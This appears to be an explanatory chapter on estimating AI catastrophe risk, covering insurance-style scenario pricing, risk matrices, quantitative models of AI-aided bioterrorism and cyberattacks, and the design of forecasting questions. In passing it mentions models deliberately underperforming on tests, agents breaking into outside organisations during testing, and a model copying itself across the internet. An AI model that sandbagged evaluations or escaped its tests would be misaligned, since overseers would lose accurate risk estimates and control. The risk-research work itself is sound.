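Ranking scenarios requires estimating how likely each one is and how much damage it would cause. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter and colleagues, December 2025) proposes that insurance underwriters, who work out what a risk should cost to insure, make these estimates.

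The proposal divides catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has imagined. Underwriters can't price anything in the last group, which stays large because people tend to expect only familiar harms (the Lucretius problem). Under this scheme, people write scenarios to imagine these catastrophes before they happen.

An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government office, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe and sends it to a separate community of underwriters. They estimate how probable the event is over a given period and how much it would cost. They also monitor real events and update their estimates of those events. The agency combines all the estimates into a running total of the risk, which decision-makers use. It publishes the total with the story, then begins another story.

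The model for this is an exercise run by the U.S. Department of the Treasury, which since 2016 has had to collect data every year from insurers in the federal terrorism insurance programme. Each year's data call has a new loss scenario, which larger insurers, among others, must answer, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal. In one scenario, a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of caesium-137 goes off at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. No such attack had happened, but the Treasury specified the wind speed and direction and asked insurers what they would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors, used three years of these scenarios to estimate how much of the losses the programme would pay and how much policyholders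 would bear.

But Carpenter and colleagues want estimates of both likelihood and losses, and the Treasury asked insurers mainly how much they would lose from the bomb. An insurer can work out its losses from a list of the buildings it covers, but it has no equivalent list for estimating the probability of an attack that has never happened.

### What the formula adds up

The simplest version of the calculation is a compound Poisson process, which insurers use for losses that come in sudden jumps:

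> X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time *t*, each Z is the loss from one of them, and X(t) is the total. Catastrophes arrive at random at a steady average rate. If the number of catastrophes tells you nothing about their size, the expected total is the expected number multiplied by the average loss:

> expected loss = rate × time × mean loss

Suppose underwriters think that AI agents will cause a major power cut once every 50 years on average, at a mean cost of $5 billion. The expected loss over five years is 0.02 × 5 × $5 billion, or $500 million. Nobody would receive a bill for that amount, because either there would be no such power cut and no loss, or there would be at least one and the loss would be in the billions. The chance of at least one in five years is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%.

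An analyst who relies only on history finds no power cuts of this kind and puts the loss at zero. Carpenter and colleagues allow that she might notice part of the imagined risk anyway. If she notices a quarter of it, her estimate is still $375 million short. This result is partly built in, because they measure her shortfall against the underwriters' figure. They assume that errors in the underwriters' loss estimates average out to zero. But the underwriters have no past catastrophes of this kind to check their estimates against, so they could all be wrong in the same direction.

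Assuming a steady rate is another simplification, as acknowledged in the proposal. Once somebody discovers a new way to break into grid computers, several attacks may follow within a month.

### Why the writers shouldn't set the price

Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. A writer who has spent weeks making a story coherent may come to think it more likely, as people can after a pre-mortem. An underwriter has no stake in the story and can say that it will almost never happen. If underwriters get more sceptical as the stories get more extreme, an alarmist story adds little to the total.

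This approach fails if the underwriters are as anxious as the people who wrote the scenarios. Overestimating the risk of one scenario could then push the total risk estimate past the point where a regulator would ban or delay a system, and an analyst who had never read that scenario might have a more accurate estimate. In the model, this is more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other scenarios to dilute the error.

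Separate teams also don't protect against the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters about the following year (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). One group estimated the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break. The second group's estimates were on average about three times as high. They should have been no higher, because any year with both events is also a year with a break in relations.

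The same thing could easily happen with AI scenarios. Suppose the chance that a cyberattack cuts off power to 100,000 people in 2027 is 4%. A more detailed version might add that the attackers used an open-weight model (30% of such attacks), that they were criminals rather than a government (half of those), and that they struck at night, when the grid company had only two people on duty (40% of the remainder). These details make the story sound more plausible, but they lower its probability to 0.24%.

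Dark Speculation asks for this sort of detail with good reason. The insurers in the Atlanta exercise couldn't have estimated their losses without the wind direction. Details also show where someone could step in, for example by adding a third person to the night shift. In the proposal's model, the only statistical benefit of more detail is that it makes the loss estimates more precise. So underwriters should probably use the full story to estimate the loss but give a probability for the plain event, "a cyberattack cuts off power to 100,000 people". This would also prevent double counting when two stories describe different routes to the same power cut.

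The agency could easily test whether added detail misleads underwriters by sending half of them the short version and half the long one. If the long version gets the higher probability, the agency shouldn't include those probabilities in its total.

### Four scenarios, ranked twice

Suppose a government team meets on 2 November 2026 to review four scenarios that underwriters have priced. The numbers are invented, and the losses include a money value for deaths, as regulators' estimates often do.

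| Scenario | Events a year | Mean loss | Expected loss in a year | Weeks until decision | Weeks the test takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot helps a novice start an epidemic | 0.001 | $200 billion | $200 million | 34 | 30 |
| AI agents cause a major power cut | 0.02 | $5 billion | $100 million | 47 | 8 |
| Fraudsters trick companies' payment agents | 40 | $1 million | $40 million | 13 | 3 |
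| Criminals use a newly published open model against hospitals | 0.5 | $60 million | $30 million | 4 | 3 |

The epidemic scenario ranks first by expected loss, followed by the power cut, the payment frauds and the hospitals. Ranking by time left instead puts the hospitals first, because the developer plans to publish the model's weights on 30 November. The payment frauds come next, then the epidemic and the power cut.

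The team should rank the scenarios by how long it can wait before starting each test, which is the time left minus the length of the test. The epidemic scenario has 34 weeks left, but its trial takes 30, so the team can wait only four. It can wait one week for the hospitals, ten for the payment frauds and 39 for the power cut. The team should therefore start the hospital test today and the epidemic trial within the month.

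The ranking by expected loss is also sensitive to errors in the estimated rates. If the underwriters had put the epidemic at one in 10,000 years instead of one in 1,000, its expected loss would be $20 million and it would fall from first place to last. Probably nobody knows this rate to within a factor of ten, whereas the deadlines are known dates. It therefore makes sense to use expected loss as a rough guide to which scenarios deserve a test, and the spare weeks to decide which test starts first. Expected loss also leaves out how much people would learn from a test, known as its value of information. And developers that have signed the EU's code of practice must assess certain risks regardless of their rank.

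### What a coloured grid can hide

Many organisations skip the arithmetic and use a risk matrix, which is quicker. Each box in the grid of likelihood and severity has a colour, usually from green to red, and they look at the red risks first.

Suppose the manufacturer's matrix counts a yearly chance under 10% as low and one between 10% and 50% as medium, and counts any loss between €1 million and €10 million as medium. A medium chance of a medium loss is yellow, and a low chance of a medium loss is green. An 11% chance of losing €1.1 million to duplicate payments is therefore yellow, and a 9% chance of losing €9 million to a fraudster who takes over the agent is green. The matrix ranks the duplicate payments first, although their expected loss is €121,000 and the takeover's is €810,000.

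The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that this problem doesn't come only from where the boundaries are drawn. When the more likely risks are also the milder ones, a matrix can do worse than picking at random. Lists of AI scenarios often follow that pattern, ranging from frequent small frauds to very rare epidemics. A matrix also groups the most extreme harms together. If its top severity band starts at $1 billion, the $5 billion power cut and the $200 billion epidemic get the same score.

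A group without numerical estimates can still use a risk matrix, and arguing about which box a risk belongs in may bring out what people know. The matrix works best for discarding scenarios that everyone rates as both unlikely and minor. Once a team has even rough estimates of probability and loss, it should multiply them instead of using the matrix.

### Slow harms

A strong objection to this approach is that it favours dramatic events over harms that build up slowly. Carpenter and colleagues deliberately leave gradual losses out of the speculation process, and admit that the people writing scenarios may be drawn to dramatic or familiar ones. The state laws count only harm from a single incident. Suppose a medical chatbot's advice is slightly too reassuring, and one person a week dies who would otherwise have gone to hospital in time. The 52 deaths in a year would exceed the legal threshold,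 but the laws would not count them because no incident killed more than one person. Slow harms also rarely have a launch date, so ranking scenarios by time left will usually put them last.

One reply is that the mathematics keeps gradual and sudden losses separate, so somebody else can study the gradual ones. That is true, but it doesn't mean anybody will. A better reply is that slow harms can be easier to study, because cases accumulate every week and nobody has to imagine them. A health service could ask:

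> Will stroke patients who asked the chatbot first arrive on average at least 30 minutes later than those who didn't, at 20 named hospitals between 1 January and 30 June 2027?

The hospitals could answer this from their records and a short questionnaire. Finding the cause would be harder, even with plenty of data, because people with milder symptoms may be more likely to ask a chatbot and also slower to leave home. With a catastrophe, the difficulty is usually a lack of data.

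Reviewers can address this by keeping slow harms on a separate list, setting the minimum level of harm for that list by the total over a year rather than by one incident, and giving each a review date even if no decision requires one. Slow harms would still compete with each other for testers, but no longer with scenarios about epidemics.

### What is easy to measure

A related objection is that teams will review whatever they can measure. A team with 100 days of testers' time could run 20 small tests of five days each, or it could spend 60 days on one difficult trial and the other 40 on eight small tests. If its managers count the questions it settles, the team will choose the 20 small tests because it can then report more settled questions at the end of the year.

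Sometimes it is right to start with the tests that take the least work. In the example with four scenarios, the payment test takes three weeks and could prevent a lot of fraud. But it is a mistake to leave a scenario off the list because testing it would take too much work. A team can avoid this by settling the list before anyone estimates the work involved, and by publishing the scenarios it has left untested, with the reason for each. If the reason is that the team doesn't know how to measure something, other researchers can work on that problem.

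Neither precaution helps with scenarios that nobody has thought of, so the team should also set aside time for open-ended search, in which testers explore a system without a question fixed in advance. The right amount of time is hard to determine. Under the rule that Carpenter and colleagues derive, an agency should keep writing new scenarios as long as the next one is worth more than it costs to write and price. But the team can't know what the next scenario is worth before knowing what it contains. Reserving a fixed share, perhaps 20 of the 100 days, is cruder but much easier to defend when a deadline is close.

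The people searching for new scenarios have biases too. Carpenter and colleagues argue that a biased search is still better than none if it keeps producing new scenarios, though its blind spots remain. They recommend using varied teams and auditing how the scenarios are generated. The 20 days should therefore go to people who didn't write the original list. They could start with the topics that have the fewest entries, perhaps agents that work together, which has two. After a year, the team can compare the list with the incidents that happened. If most of the serious incidents were never on the list, either 20 days was too few or the wrong people were searching.

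## Breaking a scenario into steps that can be measured

Ranking scenarios by expected loss requires a yearly rate for each one, and few people can say how often fraudsters will trick a payments agent next year. But a bank may know how often it recovers stolen money, and testers can check how the agent handles a suspicious email. A risk model uses such partial knowledge by dividing a scenario into linked steps. Its inputs are the number of attempts per year, the probability that each step succeeds given that the earlier ones did, and the loss if every step succeeds.

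For the fraudster who sends the manufacturer new bank details, the steps might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps succeeded |
|---|---|
| The fraudster gets into a supplier's email account | 0.5 |
| He sends new bank details before the supplier notices the break-in | 0.4 |
| The agent pays the new account before a person has phoned the supplier | 0.3 |
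| The money is gone before the bank can freeze it | 0.2 |

Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.012, so an attempt has a 1.2% chance of success. If fraudsters make 50 attempts a year and each success costs the company €114,000, it should expect to lose €68,400 a year (50 × 0.012 × €114,000).

Doubling the third step to 0.6 doubles the total to 2.4%. But the probability of a step that is already close to certain has little room to rise. If fraudsters got into email accounts 90% of the time, a perfect hacking tool would raise that step from 0.9 to 1 and the total by only 11%. So an AI system that is very good at something criminals already find easy adds little risk.

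The model also shows which step is worth testing. If the company has good data on email break-ins and is confident that the first step is between 0.45 and 0.55, the total is between about 1.1% and 1.3%. If nobody has tested the agent, the third step could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, which puts the total between 0.4% and 3.6%. The testers should spend their week on the agent because uncertainty about the third step affects the total much more.

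The company can use the same arithmetic to set a threshold. Suppose two clerks could phone suppliers about every change of bank details, which would cost €100,000 a year and stop these thefts. With the other numbers fixed, the clerks are worth the money only if the agent pays the new account more than about 44% of the time. The threshold in the hazard analysis was a single such payment in 300 runs. On cost alone, a better threshold is 132. A result near 132 would not settle whether the clerks are worth the money, because 300 runs give a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

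### From a laboratory result to an epidemic

Several AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a risk model for working out what a worrying result would mean for the public. The model covers one narrow scenario, in which up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, release a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

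The model multiplies six factors:

> expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with the relevant education and enough money. L is the share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of those who could also do so in the real world, where they would have to avoid detection. R is the share who would try in a given year, E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. Leaving out D gives the yearly chance of an epidemic.

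Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for three groups. The arrows show how the estimates change if AI systems pass two tests. In one, a controlled trial finds that the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus is ten percentage points higher with AI. In the other, expert judges rate attack plans made with AI as satisfactory.

| Factor | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
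|---|---|---|---|
| A: people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R: attempts per million people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

E is 20% and D is 2.5 million for every group. Righetti finds that the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if nobody added safeguards. His 90% ranges are wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% for the first figure and from 0.15% to 13% for the second. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

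The web summary of the same work, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives different figures, with the risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. Neither version has a date that shows which is current. The full report's figures are safer to use because it includes the inputs behind 0.15% and 1.0% and attributes 0.1% and 0.6% to its reviewers. However, its tables label O as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, although the formula treats it as a success rate, and they give graduates 33% in one place and 26% in another. Multiplying the central estimates, using 26% for graduates, gives 0.16% and 1.1%, close to the published results.

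The same multiplication gives each group's share of the risk. Before AI, the PhDs account for about three-quarters of it, although they make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model. With AI, the graduates account for about 60%.

It also shows that the laboratory trial accounts for only about a third of the increase. If only the graduates' laboratory success changes, from 1% to 11%, the yearly risk rises from 0.16% to about 0.47%. The rest of the increase comes from assumptions that AI would also help the other two groups, and that more people would try once they knew AI could help. The test of attack plans doesn't affect the estimate, because Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning roughly offsets the lower ability of the extra people who reach that stage.

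Six experts and five superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were the 0.1% and 0.6% in the web summary. They had read Righetti's draft first, so their broad agreement with him is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of their ranges for individual factors didn't overlap. Their group ranges also widened along the chain, from a factor of about ten for the number of people to a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

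Righetti considers the evidence strong for the number of people and for deaths in an epidemic, but weak for laboratory success, willingness to try and the chance that a release spreads. Laboratory success is the easiest of these last three to test, and a later section describes a real trial of AI help for novices. But the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts find it hard to set a credible baseline, partly because so much laboratory skill is tacit. Righetti also estimates that only about a third of attackers who put in one month of effort would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. A trial that pays volunteers to stay until the end could therefore overstate what real attackers would achieve.

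### Nine models of cyberattacks

Cybercrime leaves far more data than bioterrorism, and the research group SaferAI used it to try out a more detailed method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., December 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., December 2025) applies it to nine scenarios.

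The researchers listed kinds of attacker, target and attack, which gave 560 combinations. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past and dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking a power grid. They also dropped near-duplicates and attacks where they expected AI to make little difference. The nine that remained range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Two pairs each describe the same attack on a small and a large target, to see whether AI lets criminals take on bigger victims.

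All nine begin with a human attacker, so none covers an agent that breaks out of a test on its own. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours familiar attacks, but argue that new kinds would probably make up a small part of the risk over the following twelve months.

Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The team broke down the probability of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' activities into 14 tactics, such as getting initial access or moving through a network. They first estimated every factor for attacks made without AI, using crime statistics, security reports and past cases. To check that their reviewers were paying attention, they sent one of them twelve probabilities, including three they had falsified, and he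 objected to all three false ones.

The team next estimated uplift, which is how much AI increases what attackers can do. As indicators, or measurable quantities that change the estimate of a risk, they chose scores on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. For each factor, estimators considered five tasks of increasing difficulty. A typical question was how likely a criminal gang would be to succeed at a step if it had full use of a model that could solve a given task but none harder.

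These estimates form a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each uncertain quantity to the quantities that depend on it. The benchmark scores are at the top, and entering a higher score changes the probabilities of the steps below it and therefore the yearly loss. If an attacker must complete every step, the chance of success is the product of the steps' probabilities. When either of two independent routes is enough, and their chances of working are *a* and *b*, the chance that at least one works is *a* + *b* − *ab*. For example, routes with chances of 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.44.

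To include the uncertainty, a computer picks an estimator at random, draws a value for every factor from that estimator's ranges and calculates the loss. It repeats this many times to produce a range of possible losses, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation.

### The experts and their stand-ins

To collect human estimates, Murray and colleagues used a modified Delphi technique. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. For each number, every expert gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two limits. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop run by superforecasters and revised their answers alone afterwards.

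This is slow work. The model of ransomware attacks on small firms has ten factors, so with five tasks per factor, an expert could face 50 sets of estimates in every round. The team saved some effort by skipping steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time, because AI could raise their success rate by no more than about 18% (from 85% to 100%). Even so, one model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and hacking, so the nine experts worked only on small-firm ransomware.

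A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made the estimates for the other eight. The team prompted it to answer as five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

For ransomware attacks on small firms, the team had estimates from both human experts and a language model. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound when quantities are multiplied together. If three quantities were each 70% lower, their product would be 97% lower. The experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the model's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

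The experts also disagreed with each other, much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every task.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group average, as people who know they are outliers perhaps should. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. This suggests that a narrow range from one expert doesn't mean the same as a narrow range from another. It doesn't show which experts were right, since the whole group could be wrong.

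### The change in risk

The main results compare no AI, the best AI available in October 2025, and a system that can solve all the benchmark tasks. The best scores at that time were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. At that level, expected losses were higher than without AI in seven of the nine models, and rose most for amateur phishing. The estimates were significantly higher still for a system that solves every task on both benchmarks. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, so the direction of the changes matters more than their size.

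In the other two models, ransomware against large firms and espionage by top states, the expected loss was lower with October 2025 AI than in the baseline. The language model's explanation was that AI tools could mislead or hinder skilled attackers. That is possible, but the language model also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which removed some of the very large losses that had pulled up the average. The apparent fall may be due as much to how the language model made its estimates as to any real effect of AI on attackers.

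The results also don't single out one thing to test. None of the four main factors drove the increase across all nine scenarios, and all four contributed about equally to the uncertainty. Within the probability of success, AI helped more with initial access, execution (running the attacker's code) and impact (the damage itself) than with the other tactics, and testers can measure those three. But the experts disagreed most about the quantities, and no experiment can count how many criminals will start using AI. The same problem applies to the number of people who would try to start an epidemic in Righetti's model.

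In January 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested a broader use of Bayesian networks in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They want to use them to decide when the cyber risk from an AI system becomes intolerable. Like the SaferAI team, they object to thresholds that depend on capability alone. They would combine benchmarks with red-team tests and other evidence, and update the network as new information arrives. They illustrate the approach with AI-assisted phishing but don't propose a single definitive threshold.

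The Berkeley approach should work better for scenarios that no benchmark covers, whereas Murray and colleagues link each factor to just one benchmark. But the SaferAI team has already committed to estimates for nine scenarios, which other people can try to disprove.

### From benchmark scores to real attacks

The weakest step in the SaferAI models is the one from a benchmark score to a criminal's success. No objective data connect the two, so this step relies entirely on judgement. Phishing, for example, had the largest increase at October 2025 scores, but neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive anyone. The estimators had to infer from hacking puzzles how well an AI system would write a fraudulent email.

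Murray and colleagues agree that it would be better to compare attackers' success with and without AI directly. But they say such studies are expensive, can't be run realistically on state spies, and measure only existing systems. With benchmarks, experts can also estimate the risk from a future system that solves harder tasks. This is a good defence of using benchmarks for espionage but a weak one for phishing, because a company can send harmless test emails to its own staff, half of them written with AI, and count the clicks.

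Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. The best models solved about 20% of Cybench in February 2025 and 55% by October. At that pace they would have solved all of it by about August 2026. Once a benchmark is saturated, a model that barely solves the hardest task gets the same score as one that could do far more, and the estimated risk stops rising. The team therefore chose benchmarks on which models still had room to improve, but a risk model that takes months to build may be usable for only a few months. The October 2025 results are now a year old, so anyone using them should first check current scores.

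### Steps that rise together

Multiplying the probabilities of each step is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If the steps are estimated separately, the result can be badly wrong. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of four steps 90% of the time, while the rest succeed at each step 10% of the time. The average success rate for each step is 50%, and multiplying four of those gives about 6%. But the true rate of success at all four steps is about 33%, because an attacker who gets through the first step is probably skilled and likely to get through the others.

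Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking about each step assuming the attacker has completed the one before. But their models don't account for the possibility that more people will attempt attacks if attacks become more likely to succeed. Righetti's results suggest that this omission can matter a great deal. When he raises only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. When he raises only the share willing to try, to one per million, deaths stay below 33,000. When he raises both, deaths exceed 100,000.

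The benchmark scores are another shared cause of error. If a model deliberately underperforms in tests, or testers fail to bring out its full ability, every estimate that depends on its score will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility, if included, to matter more than any other factor in their models.

### Attackers who change their methods

A risk model describes one route, but attackers can take another. If the payments agent stops accepting new bank details by email, fraudsters might phone the company with a cloned voice instead. The 1.2% would fall almost to zero, but the company's losses would stay much the same. Anyone using a step-by-step model to choose a defence should therefore ask which other routes remain open and how much more money or effort they would take.

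The SaferAI models leave out the fact that defenders also adapt. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers tend to adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assume that attackers have full use of a model's dangerous abilities, since determined people can get round most safeguards. Both choices raise the estimates. Other choices may lower them, especially the treatment of rare, enormous losses, which Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates. Nobody knows whether these errors cancel out.

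### False precision

Numbers like 0.15% can make guesses look more scientific than they are. Murray and colleagues partly share this concern and call their results illustrative. They defend publishing the numbers mainly because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "significant" may have very different numbers in mind and may never find out.

A wide range can still be enough for a decision. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%. A government that would act on any yearly risk above 0.1% could act on that estimate, because nearly all the plausible values are above its limit. If its limit were 2%, the model would be little help until someone narrowed the range. The range covers only uncertainty about the inputs, so if the model leaves out an important route to an epidemic, the true risk could be higher than 13%.

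### Checking the models against real losses

Estimates of bioterrorism risk are almost impossible to check against events. If the yearly chance of an epidemic of this kind is 0.15%, there is a 97% chance of seeing none in 20 years. If the yearly chance is 1.0%, there is still an 82% chance of seeing none. Twenty years without an epidemic would therefore barely help distinguish between Righetti's two estimates, and would rule out only yearly risks above about 14%.

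Predictions about cybercrime should be easier to check, because attacks happen every day. Murray and colleagues write that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the real figures don't move, that is significant evidence against the model. One of their models implies that once AI systems saturate BountyBench, each ransomware gang will, on average, carry out substantially more double-extortion attacks, in which criminals both lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them. The team expects the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice, so others could check the prediction.

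A question based on that prediction might be:

> If an AI system solves all 40 BountyBench tasks by 31 December 2026, will the average ransomware gang carry out at least twice as many double-extortion attacks in 2027 as in 2025, according to a security company named in advance?

This question needs some repair before use. The ransomware gang Cl0p, once known for double extortion, now increasingly steals files without locking them. If other gangs did the same, the count would fall even if they attacked more victims, so the question should cover both kinds of attack. A doubling wouldn't prove that AI was responsible, because AI systems and criminal methods are changing at the same time. The answer would also arrive in early 2028, too late for most decisions about today's models.

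A controlled trial would be quicker. Researchers could ask two groups of security students to complete one step of an attack on a practice network, give only one group an AI system, and compare the difference in their results with the experts' predictions. Murray and colleagues said they wanted to register predictions before studies of this kind, which they expect to be the least noisy check available.

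## Writing forecasting questions that can be settled

The question about ransomware gangs had a benchmark, a date and a number, but it would still have failed if the gangs had stopped locking files. Questions about AI often have this problem because the technology and the words for it change while a question is open. A question can also have a clear answer that isn't useful. For example, anyone can check whether a language model has won a chess tournament, but a regulator would learn very little from the result about the risk of a catastrophe.

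### How a question goes wrong

The question "Will an AI agent hack an outside organisation during a test in 2027?" is ambiguous enough that two careful people could know everything that happened that year and still disagree about the answer. "Hack" might require breaking through a login page, or it might include opening a file that somebody forgot to protect. "A test" might or might not include a training run. The easiest way to find ambiguous terms is to ask a colleague to misread the question on purpose.

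Unspecified cases are harder to spot, because every word in the question can be clear. A developer might announce that its agent got into a university's servers, and the university might deny it. Or an agent might break in during December 2027, and the public might not hear about it until the following March. The question has no rule for either case, so whoever settles it will have to invent one after the forecasters have made their predictions.

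The literal answer to a forecasting question can miss the risk the question was meant to measure. A question about escaping agents could resolve as yes because an agent logged in to a neighbouring company's printer with the factory password, which is not the kind of escape people worry about. At a workshop on AI risk, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the subject, defined a "moderate catastrophe" as a disaster that leads a head of state or senior minister from one of five major powers to express concern in public. That is easy to check, but a president may comment on a small disaster with famous victims and ignore a larger one.

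The answer can also depend on something irrelevant. If a new law made developers publish every incident, the number of known break-ins would rise even if agents were behaving better. A badly chosen threshold can make the answer uninformative. After the break-ins of 2026, most forecasters would probably consider at least one more in 2027 very likely, so they would learn almost nothing from a yes.

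Some forecasting questions cannot be settled because no event would reveal the answer. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, includes one about how likely the first model trained with ten times GPT-4's computing power is to send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet. People could eventually find out whether the model did so, but not how likely it had been. The list marks this question as possibly unresolvable. For other questions that need judgement, it proposes a "resolution council", a group of people who would investigate and give their best estimate.

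### Repairing the question about break-ins

The version below builds on a similar question in the opening section and adds the missing rules. It is an illustration, not a live question from a forecasting platform.

> Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, will AI agents under test get into the computers of at least three outside organisations without permission, with public confirmation by 30 September 2027? An agent under test is one that its developer, or a contractor working for the developer, is running for training or evaluation. Getting in means reading, changing or running something that the computer's operator had put behind a password or another technical barrier. An outside organisation is one that has no ownership tie to the developer, does not work for it and had not agreed to take part in the test. Only the organisation that operates the computer counts towards the three. Confirmation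 means a public statement from the developer, the affected organisation or a national cybersecurity agency. If their statements conflict, three judges named before 1 January will decide by majority vote by 31 October. Without enough confirmed cases, the answer is no.

The writer can try these rules on invented cases before anyone makes a forecast.

| What happens | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| An agent finds a supplier's password in public code and reads the supplier's files | Yes |
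| An agent opens a supplier's confidential price list, which had no password | No |
| An agent breaks into a hosting company and copies the files of 40 customers | Once, for the hosting company |
| An agent gets into a hospital on 20 June, and the developer announces it on 2 August | Yes |
| The same break-in, but nobody mentions it until November | No |

The last answer is misleading, since the agent did get in. A later deadline would catch more of these cases, but an insurer that sets its 2028 prices in November 2027 couldn't wait for it, so the writer has to accept some answers like this one.

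A good final check is to give two people the rules and ten new cases, and have them answer separately. If they disagree about a case, the rules need another sentence. But each extra sentence makes the question slower to read, and forecasters who skim it may answer a different question.

### Asking experts for warning signs

A question about human extinction by 2100 would be of little practical use, however well written. The answer would come too late, and a forecaster who said 0% could never be scored as wrong, because no one would be alive to score the forecast if extinction happened. Forecasters therefore need questions about earlier events that would provide evidence about the likelihood of extinction.

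In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe a way to find such events. They worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, which includes Tetlock, and interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts for about an hour each. Most of the experts had worked on AI risk. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, which the researchers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

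The interviewer then asked for events that could happen by an early date, often 2030. Each event had to be at least 10% likely in the interviewee's view and had to change their estimate of the extinction risk a lot. The interviewee picked the best event and gave a new estimate, assuming that it had happened. They usually repeated this for two later dates. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram that splits at each event into a yes branch and a no branch, with the probability of extinction at the end of each branch.

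A team of eight turned the experts' ideas into 75 questions. For each one, the team considered how it might produce a false yes or a false no, how hard it would be to settle and how much work it would take to forecast. For example, one expert feared a "warning shot" in which AI systems shut many people out of some important part of public life and the authorities respond badly. The team's question lists several ways this could happen by 2030, such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Requiring the freeze to last over a year partly captures the fear of a bad response, because a freeze that was fixed within a week wouldn't count.

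Other ideas lost more of their original meaning when the team turned them into questions. One expert had proposed the arrival of an AI that plans and is strategically aware, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines it. The team asked whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident that such a system existed. Carlsmith can settle this by email, but the question is now about his opinion.

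The interviewers noticed that people tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events over duller, more probable ones. This is a mistake if the aim is to learn something, as the researchers' measure of a question's value shows.

### The value of an answer

Let U be the outcome people care about and c the earlier event. Value of information is how far someone expects their probability of U to move once they know whether c happened. McCaslin and colleagues measure the movement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. If the probability of U is *q* now and *p* after the answer, the divergence is:

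> D(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

There are two possible answers, so the formula weights the divergence for each by how likely that answer is:

> value of information = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

Here P(U|c) is the probability of U if c happens. The result is hard to interpret alone, and it is always small for someone who is already nearly certain about U. The researchers therefore divide it by the most that anyone with that starting probability could learn, which is the value of being told for certain whether U will happen. This maximum is the entropy of U:

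> H = −q × ln(q) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − q)

The quotient is the percentage of maximum value of information.

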